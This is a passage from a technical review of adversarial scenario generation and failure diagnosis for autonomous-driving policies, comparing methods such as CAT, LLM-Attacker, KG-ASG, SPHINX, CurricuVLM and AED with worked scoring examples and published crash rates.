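STRIVE takes six to seven minutes to alter a scene with ten vehicles. That is acceptable for a test suite but far too slow for training, where the policy keeps changing and needs new scenes thousands of times. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, replace the gradual optimisation with a choice from a short list. CAT stands for closed-loop adversarial training, and one round works as follows:

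1. Pick a recorded scene at random. The first second stays as it was, and CAT may change the other eight.
2. Ask a traffic model for 32 paths that one chosen vehicle might take, each with a probability.
3. Look up the policy's last five runs in this scene.
4. Score each of the 32 paths and select the highest-scoring one.
5. Run the policy against it, use the result for training, and store the run for the next time this scene comes up.

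The score has three factors:

score(path) = P(path) × sum over the stored runs of [P(run) × P(collision, given the path and the run)]

The first factor comes from the traffic model and favours ordinary behaviour. The other two come from the policy's driving and from checking whether the vehicles would overlap. Later collisions count slightly less because predictions become less certain with time.

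In a hypothetical example, one path is a gentle lane change that has a probability of 0.20 and would hit the ego vehicle in one of its five stored runs. Another is a sharp cut-in that has a probability of 0.06 and would hit it in four. If the runs have equal weight, the lane change scores 0.20 × 1/5 = 0.040 and the cut-in scores 0.06 × 4/5 = 0.048, so CAT uses the cut-in. Once the policy has learned to slow down and the cut-in would hit the vehicle in only one of five runs, the cut-in's score falls to 0.012 and CAT automatically switches to the lane change.

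CAT's tests also show fairly cleanly how much evidence about the policy helps. CAT made IDM crash in 71% of 100 test scenes with one stored run per scene, and in 86% with five. Against a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the rate rose from 62% to 69%. The traffic model and the list of paths stayed the same, so the extra runs probably account for the gains. CAT took 3.3 seconds per scene with five runs, while STRIVE took about 150 seconds and caused slightly fewer crashes.

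### What LLM-Attacker takes from a language model

CAT's attacker is always the vehicle that the dataset marks as relevant to the ego vehicle. *LLM-attacker* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to choose attackers. The model writes a short program that scores every nearby vehicle from its position and motion, rather than picking vehicles scene by scene itself. The highest-scoring vehicles become the attackers.

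Three copies of the language model, each with its own instructions, develop this program. The first writes it, and a simulation then measures how often the chosen attackers cause a crash. The second suggests changes based on the program and its success rate, and the third rewrites the code. The cycle repeats eight times, with up to 11 candidate versions in each round, and the program then stays fixed.

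In LLM-Attacker, the language model's general knowledge affects which vehicles attack, while a traffic model and the policy's recent driving determine how they move. As in CAT, the traffic model proposes paths, and LLM-Attacker chooses those most likely to collide with the paths the policy took in its own recent runs. It repeats this choice during training as the policy changes.

SPHINX (Do et al.) nevertheless groups LLM-Attacker with ChatScene as methods that rely primarily on generic priors. This description is fair for how LLM-Attacker chooses the attacker, but it omits the part of the system that responds most directly to the policy.

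Even the feedback used to improve the program may contain little information about the policy under test. All three development runs ended with success rates of at least 83%. In the final tests, only a car that replayed its recorded path without reacting to other vehicles crashed that often, while the trained policy crashed in about half of the scenes. Mei and colleagues therefore presumably developed the program against the replayed car, in which case the language model learned which vehicles are well placed to hit a car that never reacts.

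This table shows how often the trained policy crashed when different methods chose the attackers:

| Method of choosing attackers | One attacker | Two attackers | Five attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.1% | 26.9% | 36.9% |
| Shortest time to collision | 37.9% | 45.4% | 54.0% |
| Kinetic field, a formula for the danger from a moving vehicle | 37.5% | 44.6% | 54.8% |
| Language model's program | 45.0% | 50.8% | 54.8% |

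Source: Mei and colleagues.

The language model's program beats the best simple rule by about seven percentage points when there is one attacker. Its advantage over the kinetic field disappears with five attackers, presumably because almost any sensible method then includes the vehicle that matters. It is unclear how much of the seven-point gap comes from knowledge of traffic, because the program went through rounds of revision and selection by success rate, while the simple rules apparently did not. A fairer comparison would tune the weights of a hand-written formula in the same way.

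In one left-turn scene, the program made a better choice than the two simple rules. It picked the oncoming car, and the ego vehicle failed to react in time. One rule picked a car from the right and the other picked a car in the next lane, and neither car caused a collision.

### How the search has changed by 2026

In *KG-ASG*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) keep the list of 32 candidate paths but choose the type of crash before searching. They fine-tuned a small language model on 1,500 examples built from crash types, accident records and traffic rules. For each scene, the model selects a collision type (such as a rear-end crash), one main attacker and up to two supporting vehicles. The supporting vehicles reduce the ego vehicle's room to escape but must not hit it.

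KG-ASG then runs the policy. If the ego vehicle escapes, the next attempt, one of up to five, depends on how it did so:

- If it braked early, the danger appears later and leaves less room to brake.
- If it steered away, the other vehicles block that side more tightly.
- If the vehicles reached the conflict point at different times, the search brings their arrivals together.

The search also aims each new attempt at the path the ego vehicle has just driven. That path is more informative than a collision flag, but it doesn't show why the policy drove that way. A policy might brake early because it recognised the threat or because it brakes for everything.

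The retries raised the collision rate by 8.0 percentage points for IDM, and by 7.2 and 14.0 points for two other controllers. These gains are measured against no retries, so some of the improvement may come from making more attempts rather than from choosing them well. The retries added only 5.4 seconds to the average time per scene, raising it from 5.5 to 10.9 seconds.

Like LLM-Attacker, KG-ASG uses general knowledge to select the participants and the policy's behaviour to shape the details. The main change since Adaptive Stress Testing, which accepted any crash, is that KG-ASG specifies which participant should hit the ego vehicle, and in what kind of conflict, before it searches for a path.

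### Different faults, same score

Do and colleagues make four objections to outcome feedback, arguing from the structure of the problem. They do not measure how often each difficulty occurs, but the search papers contain some relevant evidence.

A central objection to this kind of search is that very different faults can produce the same loss. A common remedy is to sort the crashes after the search. STRIVE groups them by the direction and heading of the other vehicle at impact, and a person then names each group, for example "head on". KING groups its crashes in a similar way.

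KG-ASG also specifies the intended crash and checks whether it happened. An intermediate version of the system caused collisions in 92.8% of scenes, but only 68.8% of scenes had a valid crash with the main attacker and no other violation. The figures for the full system were 92.6% and 92.2%. The collision rate alone would not have shown this large difference in quality.

Neither remedy reaches the cause inside the policy, so a developer still can't tell whether to fix its perception or its control.

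### Crashes that exploit a loophole

A search maximises whatever score it is given, even if it does so through a loophole. In Koren and colleagues' tests, any collision counted as a failure, so the search produced pedestrians who turned into the car. The researchers propose counting only collisions for which the car is responsible. This is harder than it sounds because it requires formal rules of blame for many road situations.

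Penalising unlikely behaviour also helps, but a large reward for crashing can outweigh the penalty. Strict limits avoid that trade-off. Without limits, KG-ASG caused collisions in 96.2% of scenes, and 58.8% involved excessive acceleration. With traffic rules and physical limits, the collision rate was still 92.4%, while excessive acceleration fell to 13.0%. Most of the attack's success therefore did not depend on extreme driving. Wang and colleagues describe their limits as hard, but 13.0% is a high rate of exceptions for a hard limit. Other filters remove collisions that no driver could avoid.

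None of these measures would detect an error in the simulator, such as tyres with too little grip, because the search and the checks rely on the same simulated physics. Finding such an error requires repeating the crash in another simulator or on a test track.

### The same easy attack again and again

A search can also settle on a few attacks that work and ignore the rest. This is partly deliberate in Adaptive Stress Testing. Once the search has found a failure, the reward encourages it only to make that failure more likely, not to find a different one.

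Starting from many different scenes reduces the problem. CAT draws on 500 recorded scenes and shows examples of nine types of crash. KING's crashes were spread fairly evenly over six groups, including cut-ins, head-on collisions and crashes at intersections. In STRIVE, different vehicles can be the attacker in different scenes, because the attacker is not fixed in advance.

However, this variety comes largely from the starting scenes. CAT, KING and STRIVE attack only with vehicles, so they cannot produce a pedestrian who steps into the road, however many scenes they start from. Some newer methods directly reward the search for finding failures that differ from those it has already found.

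### Too few crashes or too many

Finally, a collision score provides little guidance when failures are very rare or very common. Each result carries one bit of information if half of all runs end in a crash, but only about 0.08 bits on average if 1% or 99% do.

When failures are rare, researchers usually also score the runs that do not fail. Lee and colleagues subtract the miss distance from the reward, and Koren and colleagues subtract 1,000 points for each metre between the car and the pedestrian. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) describes a more general version, with an optional reward term that ranks the runs without a failure. Researchers can also count near misses as failures, as *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) mentions. Distance is an imperfect measure of danger, because two cars in neighbouring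 lanes may pass safely within a metre of each other, while a car 20 metres away on a collision course is a serious threat.

Miss distance doesn't help when nearly every run ends in a crash, but likelihood still does, because it separates crashes that need bizarre behaviour from those that could happen on an ordinary day. Another option is differential Adaptive Stress Testing, in which Lee and colleagues run two systems side by side and reward the search only when the system under test fails and the other does not. If the second system is an earlier version of the same policy, the search targets faults that the update introduced rather than weaknesses both versions share.

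Do and colleagues also point out that the policy and the generator change together during training, so attacks that worked earlier may no longer work. CAT's stored runs are meant to deal with this, and they mostly can, because new runs replace old ones. But CAT updates a scene's runs only when that scene comes up again. Since scenes are chosen at random from a set of 400, some of the five stored runs may show how an earlier version of the policy drove.

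## What does diagnosing a failure add to knowing that one occurred?

A diagnosis explains why a crash happened, which determines what to change in the next scenes. In the wrong-way crash, the policy may have braked late because it focused on the buildings beside the road. If so, new scenes should change the buildings. But if it detected the oncoming vehicle and didn't treat it as a reason to brake, training on scenes with different buildings will help little.

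SPHINX, by Do and colleagues, tries to work out such causes automatically and in detail. It scores every frame of a run, uses a vision-language model to diagnose the most suspicious stretches, and has a language model write new scenes based on the diagnosis. Other systems reduce the diagnosis to a direction or a type of scene, or skip it and measure how often the policy fails under different conditions.

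### Scoring each frame

SPHINX looks for misplaced attention, uncertainty and abrupt control.

To locate the policy's attention, it uses CRAFT, a tool that splits a neural network's internal activations into recurring visual patterns, or concepts, such as pavement or an oncoming car. Each concept k has an activation α_k, which gives its strength, and a heat map of where it appears in the image. SPHINX weights the concepts by strength:

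weight of concept k = exp(λ × |α_k|) / sum over all concepts j of exp(λ × |α_j|)

A larger λ gives the strongest concept more of the total. SPHINX keeps the top few concepts, rescales their weights to add up to 1, and averages their heat maps into a single map, M_t, for frame t. The mismatch is the share of this heat that falls in the wrong places:

Γ_t = 1 − (heat of M_t inside R_t) / (total heat of M_t + ε)

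R_t is the part of the image that matters for driving, such as the lane and nearby vehicles, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If 20% of the heat lies inside R_t, the mismatch is 0.8.

To measure uncertainty, SPHINX runs the policy several times on the same frame with small random changes to the image or inside the network. It sorts the resulting steering, throttle and brake values into bins and calculates the entropy H of each control:

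H = −sum over bins i of p_i × ln(p_i)

U_t = ω_steering × H_steering + ω_throttle × H_throttle + ω_brake × H_brake

Here p_i is the share of runs that fall in bin i, and the weights ω add up to 1. If all ten runs steer straight, the steering entropy is 0. If five steer left and five steer right, it is 0.69. It is also 0.69 if five steer straight and five steer just far enough left to land in the next bin, because the measure doesn't depend on how far apart the bins are.

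The third number measures how abruptly the controls change:

Δ_t = √[(change in steering)² + (change in throttle)² + (change in braking)²]

The changes are relative to the previous frame. A variant that also uses the frame before that is more sensitive to swerving back and forth. SPHINX then adds everything into one salience score:

ρ_t = λ_g × Γ_t + λ_u × U_t + λ_Δ × Δ_t

The three weights λ set how much each warning sign counts.

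The wrong-way crash reveals a weakness in this score. These are the policy's controls before retraining:

| Frame | Steering | Throttle | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | +0.005 | 0.071 | 0 |
| 175 | +0.001 | 0.103 | 0 |
| 177 | −0.001 | 0.119 | 0 |
| 179 | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0 |
| 180 | +0.087 | 0 | 1.000 |

Source: Do and colleagues.

Between frames 179 and 180, Δ is √(0.087² + 0.120² + 1²), or about 1.01. Between frames 177 and 179, the controls barely change. The abruptness measure is therefore high when the policy finally brakes, but near zero in the earlier frames, when it should have braked. A policy that attends to the oncoming vehicle and still confidently drives into it would score low on all three measures. When SPHINX has no map of the relevant regions, it leaves out the mismatch measure, and a policy that confidently does nothing can then go unnoticed until the last moment.

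### From suspicious frames to a new scene

Grouping the frames partly makes up for this. SPHINX marks every frame whose salience exceeds a threshold and groups marked frames that are close together. It then cuts out a window around the most salient frame in each group, with a fixed number of frames before and after it. If that frame is the emergency stop in frame 180 and the window starts ten frames earlier, the window includes the whole period when the policy failed to brake.

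A vision-language model, the critic, receives the window with the heat maps, scores, controls and data about the other vehicles. It labels the driving as reasonable, hesitant or unreasonable and describes the type of failure, the visual evidence, the control pattern, the other road user's role and the severity. The critic labelled the wrong-way case hesitant because the vehicle was visible but the policy didn't commit to avoiding it early enough.

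The labels are coarse. In another crash, a vehicle turns across the ego vehicle's path from the right. The policy keeps the throttle near its maximum, never brakes harder than 0.035, and steers sharply in the last frame. Do and colleagues describe this as hesitant too, although holding nearly full throttle looks more like misplaced confidence. A generator that received only the label couldn't tell the two crashes apart, so most of the information has to come from the written account.

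Another language model, the planner, turns this account into a plan for a new scene, and a compiler translates the plan into a simulator program. In principle, SPHINX looks for the scene x with the highest alignment to the diagnosis χ:

Align(x, χ) = average of m(run, χ) over the policy's runs in x

The score m, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly a run shows the diagnosed fault. The rule therefore ranks a scene that reproduces that fault above one that merely ends in a crash. SPHINX can't optimise the score directly, so it samples candidate scenes and repairs or discards those that break its feasibility rules or no longer contain the diagnosed condition.

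### One crash, four training needs

Do and colleagues divide the wrong-way crash into four problems, each with its own training data:

| Diagnosed problem | Data to correct it |
|---|---|
| The car doesn't slow down as it approaches the intersection. | The same intersection, with rewards for releasing the throttle and braking before the conflict |
| Attention is spread over the road surface, lane markings and buildings. | The same wrong-way vehicle against different backgrounds, with training targets that direct attention to the vehicle |
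| The policy doesn't commit early to one way out. | Demonstrations of early, smooth steering |
| The policy doesn't treat the visible vehicle as a reason to take avoiding action. | Variants in which the vehicle is the main threat, with labels that link its presence to timely avoidance |

A diagnosis is much more specific than a collision flag. But all four remedies also change what the policy learns to do, through rewards, demonstrations, labels or attention targets. Some of the benefit of a diagnosis may therefore come from better training signals rather than better scenes.

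The published control data don't support every part of the diagnosis. Do and colleagues say that the policy "oscillates", but its steering stays between −0.001 and +0.005 until the final frame. The oscillation may have happened in frames they didn't print. They also say that the policy approaches too fast, but the printed data include only steering, throttle and braking, not speed.

The problems with attention and threat recognition are also partly rival explanations. Either the oncoming vehicle had too little influence on the policy's internal representation of the scene, or the policy represented it well enough but failed to act on it. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) distinguishes such cases by training a simple classifier, or probe, to detect an object from a model's last-layer activations. If both the probe and the model fail,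 the information is probably missing, and a better vision component may help. If the probe succeeds where the model fails, the information is there but the model isn't using it, which suggests a training problem. A probe for oncoming vehicles could presumably distinguish between the two explanations for the wrong-way crash.

### How far to trust the diagnosis

Do and colleagues tested whether their heat maps show what drives the policy. They masked the hottest regions of each image in a 13-frame steering sequence and ran the policy again. Its steering changed clearly in the early and middle frames. Around the eighth frame, the original and altered runs converged on the same hard turn, with steering near −1.0. As a control, they masked the same number of patches, two per frame, at random, and the steering hardly changed.

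The random-patch control rules out the simplest objection, that covering any part of the image would disturb the policy. But 13 consecutive frames of one manoeuvre are closer to one observation than to 13. A tool that found the right regions in only half of all sequences would pass a single test like this half the time. The random patches are also an easy comparison because many of them presumably cover sky or empty road. A harder control would mask vehicles and lane markings that the heat map ranks as unimportant. The test measured steering, but the main fault in the wrong-way crash was late braking.

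Heat maps are also easy to overinterpret. In one example, Do and colleagues say the highlighted regions fit a steering value of +0.165, which they describe as a left turn. For the crossing vehicle, they describe negative values as steering left. Unless the two examples use opposite conventions, one of these descriptions is backwards, and the heat map still seemed to fit.

A critic could still draw the wrong conclusion from a faithful heat map. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested ten driving models and three general vision-language models of about eight billion parameters each on causal questions about driving scenes. One of the driving models, ImpromptuVLA-7B, answered 69% of 7,285 questions correctly, but its explanations scored 1.12 out of 2 for identifying the mechanism and 0.63 out of 2 for recognising the conditions on which it depends. A critic can be much stronger than these small models,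 but the result shows that a model can often choose the right answer without explaining it well.

A critic may also describe what usually causes such crashes instead of what happened in this one. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) checks for this by asking for an explanation with the image and again without it. If the explanation stays the same, it probably comes from general knowledge. A critic that relies on such knowledge would turn SPHINX back into a prior-driven generator.

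### When the critic names the wrong cause

Suppose the policy braked late because it misjudged how fast the gap was closing, but the critic attributed the late braking to the buildings. The planner would then write scenes with new buildings without changing the closing speed. SPHINX's checks might not catch the mistake, because they compare the new scene with the diagnosis rather than the true cause. Do and colleagues suggest that the alignment score could measure how well a critique of the new run agrees with the original one. But if the same critic made the same mistake twice, the two critiques would agree and the wrong diagnosis would seem confirmed.

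Retraining might still help after a wrong diagnosis because every new scene would contain a wrong-way vehicle. Better driving afterwards is therefore weak evidence that the diagnosis was right, especially when the policy trains on all four remedies together. The main harm from a wrong diagnosis is probably wasted scenes, although an attention target aimed at the wrong object could make the policy worse. If the crash persists, the next round of diagnosis may find the cause.

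A more direct check is to change only the suspected cause before retraining. If the policy brakes just as late with the buildings removed, the buildings probably did not cause the late braking.

### Smaller diagnoses from vision-language models

In *CurricuVLM* (Sheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the vision-language model GPT-4o describes each crash or other safety violation from a few key frames. After 20 such events, it looks for patterns and writes a summary of the situation, the likely reasons, a recommendation and a "critical area". In the paper's example, the car responds late to vehicles merging into its lane, and the critical area is to the left and right.

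Only the critical area reaches the scene generator, and it can contain only four values: front, behind, left and right. The rest of the method is close to CAT, but Sheng and colleagues add a filter, C, to the score for each candidate path:

score(path) = P(path) × sum over runs and times t of [P(run up to t) × λ^t × C]

As in CAT, P(path) comes from a traffic model and later collisions count less. Here λ, a number below 1, sets how much less. C is 1 if the path hits the ego vehicle at time t from a flagged side, and 0 otherwise.

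In an invented example, a car cutting in from the left has a probability of 0.20 and would hit the ego vehicle in two of five stored runs. A car approaching from behind has a probability of 0.15 and would hit it in four. Ignoring the discount for time, their scores without the filter are 0.08 and 0.12, so the search selects the car from behind. If GPT-4o has flagged only the left, the score of the car from behind falls to 0 and the search selects the cut-in. The filter replaces the higher-scoring attack with one that targets the diagnosed weakness, which is worthwhile only if the diagnosis is right.

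Sheng and colleagues tested this by disabling the policy's lidar, its laser distance sensor, in one direction at a time and recording where the generated attackers appeared. When they disabled the front sensor, most attackers appeared in front, and the other three directions showed the same pattern. Because the researchers knew the true fault, this is a stronger test than asking whether an explanation sounds plausible.

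Removing the language model's analysis raised the crash rate after retraining from 25.1% to 32.6%, but this doesn't show that a language model was needed. A car that can't detect anything on its left will probably have more collisions on that side, and the simulator already records where every vehicle is. A program that counted the side of impact in the last 20 crashes might flag the same side, but Sheng and colleagues didn't compare the analysis with such a count. Their mathematical proof that training converges doesn't show that a language model was needed either, because it assumes that the model's analysis is accurate and unbiased.

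*CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts from cases in which a policy's planned path would hit something. It draws the policy's detections, predictions and plan on images from six cameras. GPT-4o then scores how likely it is that the foreground, the background or the weather caused the failure, and names the specific factor if a category's confidence score exceeds 0.8. A language model turns this into a request for data, such as dim scenes with unclear road markings. The system finds matching scenes in the training set and uses their descriptions and layouts to generate new video.

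These three categories describe the scene, not a fault in the policy's perception, decision or timing. "Foreground" is especially vague, since every collision with another road user involves something in the foreground. The categories came from only 27 failures, which experts annotated by hand. The step-by-step method produced written causes closer to the experts' accounts than a single direct question to GPT-4o did, reducing a measure of the difference in meaning from 4.72 to 3.49. It also scored 91.85% on one measure of how well it identified the category.

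But an explanation can match an expert's and still be wrong. In the paper's printed example, the expert account and both model accounts give a slippery road as the cause. Ma and colleagues, however, count a failure when a planned path comes too close to another object in a recording. The car never drives that path, so tyre grip can't have caused the failure. A slippery road is a typical explanation for a crash in the rain, but here the rain might instead have made the scene harder to see.

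### Measuring failure rates instead

A system can also adapt training to a policy's weaknesses without explaining why the policy fails. Niu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula*, run the policy on a random sample from a library of motorway scenarios and record whether each run ends in an accident. They train a small neural network on these results to predict the chance of an accident in every scenario in the library, including those the policy hasn't driven. They then sample scenarios for the next training batch in proportion to each one's predicted chance of an accident.

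*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts scenarios into bins of known difficulty, which makes the measurement easier to interpret. Vision-language-action models are policies that combine a vision-language model with driving commands. The paper shares several authors with CurricuVLM, but its generator uses measured failure rates, while the older system used GPT-4o's analysis.

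The researchers rebuild real streets in 3D and insert a parked vehicle with a pedestrian who walks out from behind it. They control the difficulty through the time to collision, d, at the moment the pedestrian first becomes visible. The ego vehicle is then travelling at 4 metres per second and is 4d metres from the pedestrian. A reaction time of half a second uses up 2 metres, and the car should stop 1 metre short, which leaves 4d − 3 metres for braking. The required deceleration is

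a = 4² / (2 × (4d − 3)) = 8 / (4d − 3)

With 2 seconds to collision, the car has to brake at 1.6 metres per second squared, and with 1.1 seconds, at 5.7. Luo and colleagues divide this range into four bins and test the policy on 50 scenes in each. A scene counts as a failure if the policy's plan leads to a collision at any of several checkpoints around the pedestrian's appearance. The four failure rates form the failure map, which determines how many new training scenes each bin receives:

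q(b) = max(m(b), e) / sum over all bins of max(m(b), e)

Here m(b) is the failure rate in bin b, q(b) is that bin's share of the new scenes, and e is a minimum weight that keeps every bin in use. Luo and colleagues set e to 0.05 and generate 400 scenes per round after the first. With invented failure rates, the rule works out like this:

| Bin | Failure rate | Weight | Share | New scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
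| Hardest | 0.60 | 0.60 | 57.1% | 229 |
| Hard | 0.30 | 0.30 | 28.6% | 114 |
| Moderate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 9.5% | 38 |
| Easiest | 0 | 0.05 | 4.8% | 19 |

Without the minimum, the easiest bin would receive no new scenes, and the policy might lose a skill. Luo and colleagues remeasure the rates after each round, so the quotas change as the policy improves.

The map is easier to check than a written diagnosis because anyone with the same scenes can repeat the measurement. It is still imprecise. With 50 scenes per bin, a failure rate of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.06, and an error of that size would change the second bin's quota from 114 scenes to roughly 95 or 131. The rule also keeps assigning scenes to a bin even when more scenes can't fix its failures, such as when the camera image is too coarse to show the pedestrian.

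Like a search, the map covers only the scenario family that people chose in advance. Luo and colleagues had to define seven new bins for stop signs, based partly on when a crossing vehicle arrives.

Measuring each stage of the encounter separately can show more precisely where a fault lies. Before retraining, a policy called ReCogDrive planned to slow down in advance in 30% of the relevant checks, but it planned additional braking in response to the pedestrian in only 4.5% of scenes. A developer could conclude that the response to a visible pedestrian needs work without knowing what the network was attending to. Another policy, LAW, avoided a predicted collision in 96.7% of checks, but it did so by hardly moving, and it also braked needlessly in every paired control check.

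### How much access each method needs

Methods that try to explain a failure generally need more information from inside the policy:

| Method | Information about the policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SPHINX | Internal activations, repeated outputs for each frame, controls | Written diagnosis of a failure window |
| CorrectAD | Detections, predictions and planned path | Scene-related cause and a data request |
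| CurricuVLM | Images of failures, recent runs, action probabilities | Directions in which the policy is weak |
| Failure map | Planned paths at set checkpoints | Failure rate for each difficulty bin |
| Niu and colleagues' predictor | Whether each run ended in an accident | Accident probability for each scenario |

A manufacturer can supply all of this, but a regulator or outside tester may be able to observe only what the car does. An outsider could still use part of SPHINX by calculating the abruptness from the controls alone. If they could also feed images to the policy, they could estimate its uncertainty by altering those images slightly. Only the heat map requires internal activations.

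An outsider can also test causes by observing behaviour. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) does this for six published driving policies. It edits each real camera frame in two ways, removing the pedestrian or making the scene look like night, and uses a separate detector to verify every edit. It then compares the policy's planned path before and after the edit. When the pedestrian stood on the planned path, only 1.9% of responses were genuine avoidance. For every policy, the median change in distance from the pedestrian was at most 3 centimetres.

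The plans therefore barely depended on the pedestrian, a conclusion that requires no heat map or critic. The test can't show whether the policies failed to detect the pedestrian or detected and ignored them. It is also open-loop and needs hundreds of frames to measure sensitivity to a hazard reliably. For the wrong-way crash, the equivalent test would remove the oncoming vehicle from frames 170 to 179. If the throttle still rose as before, the vehicle had little or no influence on the policy's controls in those frames, even if the heat map highlighted it.

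## Which approach finds more of the ways a policy can fail?

Prior-driven generation probably finds more kinds of failure than failure-driven generation, which produces more examples of the kinds already found. Diagnosing a crash can explain it in detail, but doesn't show how many other faults the policy has. This conclusion rests partly on arithmetic and argument, because the published comparisons measure coverage only indirectly.

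### Why coverage has no agreed measure

A test set's true coverage can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many distinct ways a policy can fail. If a developer has found six faults, the policy may have seven or seventy. Even the count of six is uncertain, since two crashes that look different may come from the same fault.

Researchers disagree about what to count when measuring coverage. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) describes measures based on sequences of manoeuvres and on parameter values, and cites a definition of "scenario coverage" that did not include a way to calculate it. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) distinguishes between coverage of scenarios, situations and requirements.

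The simplest measure is the number of scenario families in which the policy fails. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, on 14 driving skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in. They chose skills whose crash types account for 63.3% of the reported crashes in the surrounding county. Autoware collided at least once in eight of the 14. This count is easy to understand, but it depends on how finely the tester divides scenarios into families. One fault, such as late braking, can also cause crashes in several families.

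Another measure is how much of a family's parameter space the tests fill. In a cut-in, for example, the gap and the relative speed form a two-dimensional area, and each test is a point in it. *Part I* of the same study (2026) treats a passed test as evidence about nearby values too, within a distance that shrinks as the test gets harder:

radius = 1 / risk

The risk depends on how hard the policy has to brake to avoid a collision. For cut-ins, the researchers used 11,701 recorded examples to choose 36 tests, which they consider enough for 95% confidence. But they assume that a policy that passes one test will also pass very similar ones. This is reasonable for a policy that brakes according to a simple formula, but less so for a neural network whose behaviour can change abruptly.

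A third option is to count distinct failures directly. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares a generator's output with failures found by random simulation and reports a coverage of 0.80, where 1 would be complete. This method comes closest to measuring true coverage, but it works only when failures are common enough to find by chance, and a special generator is least needed in those cases.

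### A budget of 120 scenes

An invented example shows how the two approaches can differ. A policy fails in 10 scenario families out of many. A large model lists 40 families, including 8 of those 10, and a tester can run at most 120 scenes. Each scene in a failing family has a 30% chance of triggering the fault.

If the tester divides the budget evenly, each listed family gets three scenes. The chance that at least one of the three triggers the fault is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The tester can expect to expose about 5.3 failing families (8 × 0.66) and 7.2 failing scenes (8 × 3 × 0.3).

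The policy has already failed in 3 of the 10 families. A failure-driven generator generates all 120 scenes from those 3 families and produces 120 × 0.3 = 36 failing scenes, but it finds no other family in which the policy fails.

The tester can also try a few scenes from every listed family and spend the rest on families that are known to fail. Suppose the model's list includes the three families already seen, so that five of its eight failing families are new:

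| How the tester spends 120 scenes | New failing families found | Failing scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per listed family | 3.3 | 7 |
| 2 per listed family, 40 on known failures | 2.6 | 17 |
| 1 per listed family, 80 on known failures | 1.5 | 26 |
| All on known failures | 0 | 36 |

The first 40 broad scenes find 1.5 new families on average, the next 40 add about 1.1, and the last 40 add 0.7. Because returns fall, it makes sense to switch to known failures at some point. When to switch depends on whether the developer needs to discover faults or collect many examples of each one. No split finds the two failing families missing from the model's list.

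The result depends heavily on the quality of that list. If it contained only two of the ten failing families, the even split would expose 1.3 of them on average. The example also gives both methods the same 30% trigger rate, although a search that tunes speeds and gaps would probably do better. At a rate of 80%, the failure-driven generator would produce 96 failing scenes but still find no new family.

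It is also unrealistic to assume that all families have the same trigger rate. In the eight skills that Autoware failed, the share of runs ending in a collision ranged from 2.6% for an unprotected left turn to 78.8% for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Three random runs per skill would have exposed 4.8 of the eight faults on average, compared with 6.0 if every skill had failed at the average rate of 37%. Giving every skill the same few runs therefore finds fewer faults than the average rate suggests, and would have had only about a 7% chance of catching the left-turn fault. Before the first crash, a tester could use near misses to decide which families need more scenes.

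### Can a failure-driven generator find an unseen fault?

Failure-driven generation can't target a fault that has never appeared, and it may miss some that have. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), a generator learned to produce sensor errors that lead to collisions at a four-way intersection. Failures involving vehicles from the north were much more frequent and soon dominated its training data, so it missed those involving vehicles from the other directions. The researchers solved this by training a separate generator for each direction, which they could do only because they already knew which four cases to separate.

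One reply is that the first rollouts can be much broader than a list of dangers. Liu, Wang and colleagues had Autoware drive about 3,500 laps of a simulated test town in continuous traffic, with some of the other vehicles made more dangerous. When another car slightly encroached on its path in a small roundabout, Autoware planned a new path, hit a software error and stayed where it was. The error occurred only when the two vehicles were in particular positions relative to each other. The researchers reported the error, and Autoware's developers fixed it.

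In another case, Autoware stopped during a left turn on a green light because it predicted that a car on the crossing road would run a red light. Its prediction software ignored traffic signals, a limitation documented in its manual. A list of dangerous situations would probably not include this one, since the other driver did nothing wrong. A test that records only collisions would also miss it. The failures testers find therefore depend on what they measure as well as on which scenes they test.

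Researchers can also reward a search for variety. A simple version is

score = danger + β × distance from the most similar failure found so far

Suppose β is 1. An exact repeat of a known crash, with danger 1.0 and distance 0, scores 1.0. A near miss with danger 0.8 and distance 0.5 scores 1.3, so the search explores the near miss. Distance is hard to define. If it compares the vehicles' paths, a scenario can score higher just because the attacker takes a slightly different route, even when the policy makes the same mistake.

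Another reply is that a developer can fix the first three families of failures and repeat the process, so that new failures have to come from elsewhere. *Lamarck's Driving School* similarly finds that the most valuable training scenes change as a policy improves. But if the simulator has no cyclists, repeating the process won't reveal a fault in how the policy responds to them.

### AED: a separate reward for each type of accident

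Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *AED* that general measures of variety often produce differences that mean little to people. Their system uses a language model to write a separate reward for each of three types of accident: collisions while the policy changes lanes to the left, collisions while it changes lanes to the right, and rear-end collisions.

For each accident type, GPT-4o describes the accident, sets out when the policy is at fault, and writes six candidate reward functions. Reinforcement learning trains a group of attacking vehicles with each function, and a person uses crash statistics and videos to choose the best one. The system then uses examples to learn an additional reward that favours the intended accident type over other types and over crashes that aren't the policy's fault.

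In almost every setting, AED found or nearly found all three types. VDARS, an earlier method that uses one hand-written reward, typically found one or two. The following table shows how often each method caused an accident that was the policy's fault, with two attackers on a motorway and a planning-based policy:

| Accident type | AED | VDARS |
|---|---|---|
| Left lane change | 100% | 34.2% |
| Right lane change | 95.0% | 39.6% |
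| Rear-end | 60.6% | 2.3% |

Source: Qiu and colleagues.

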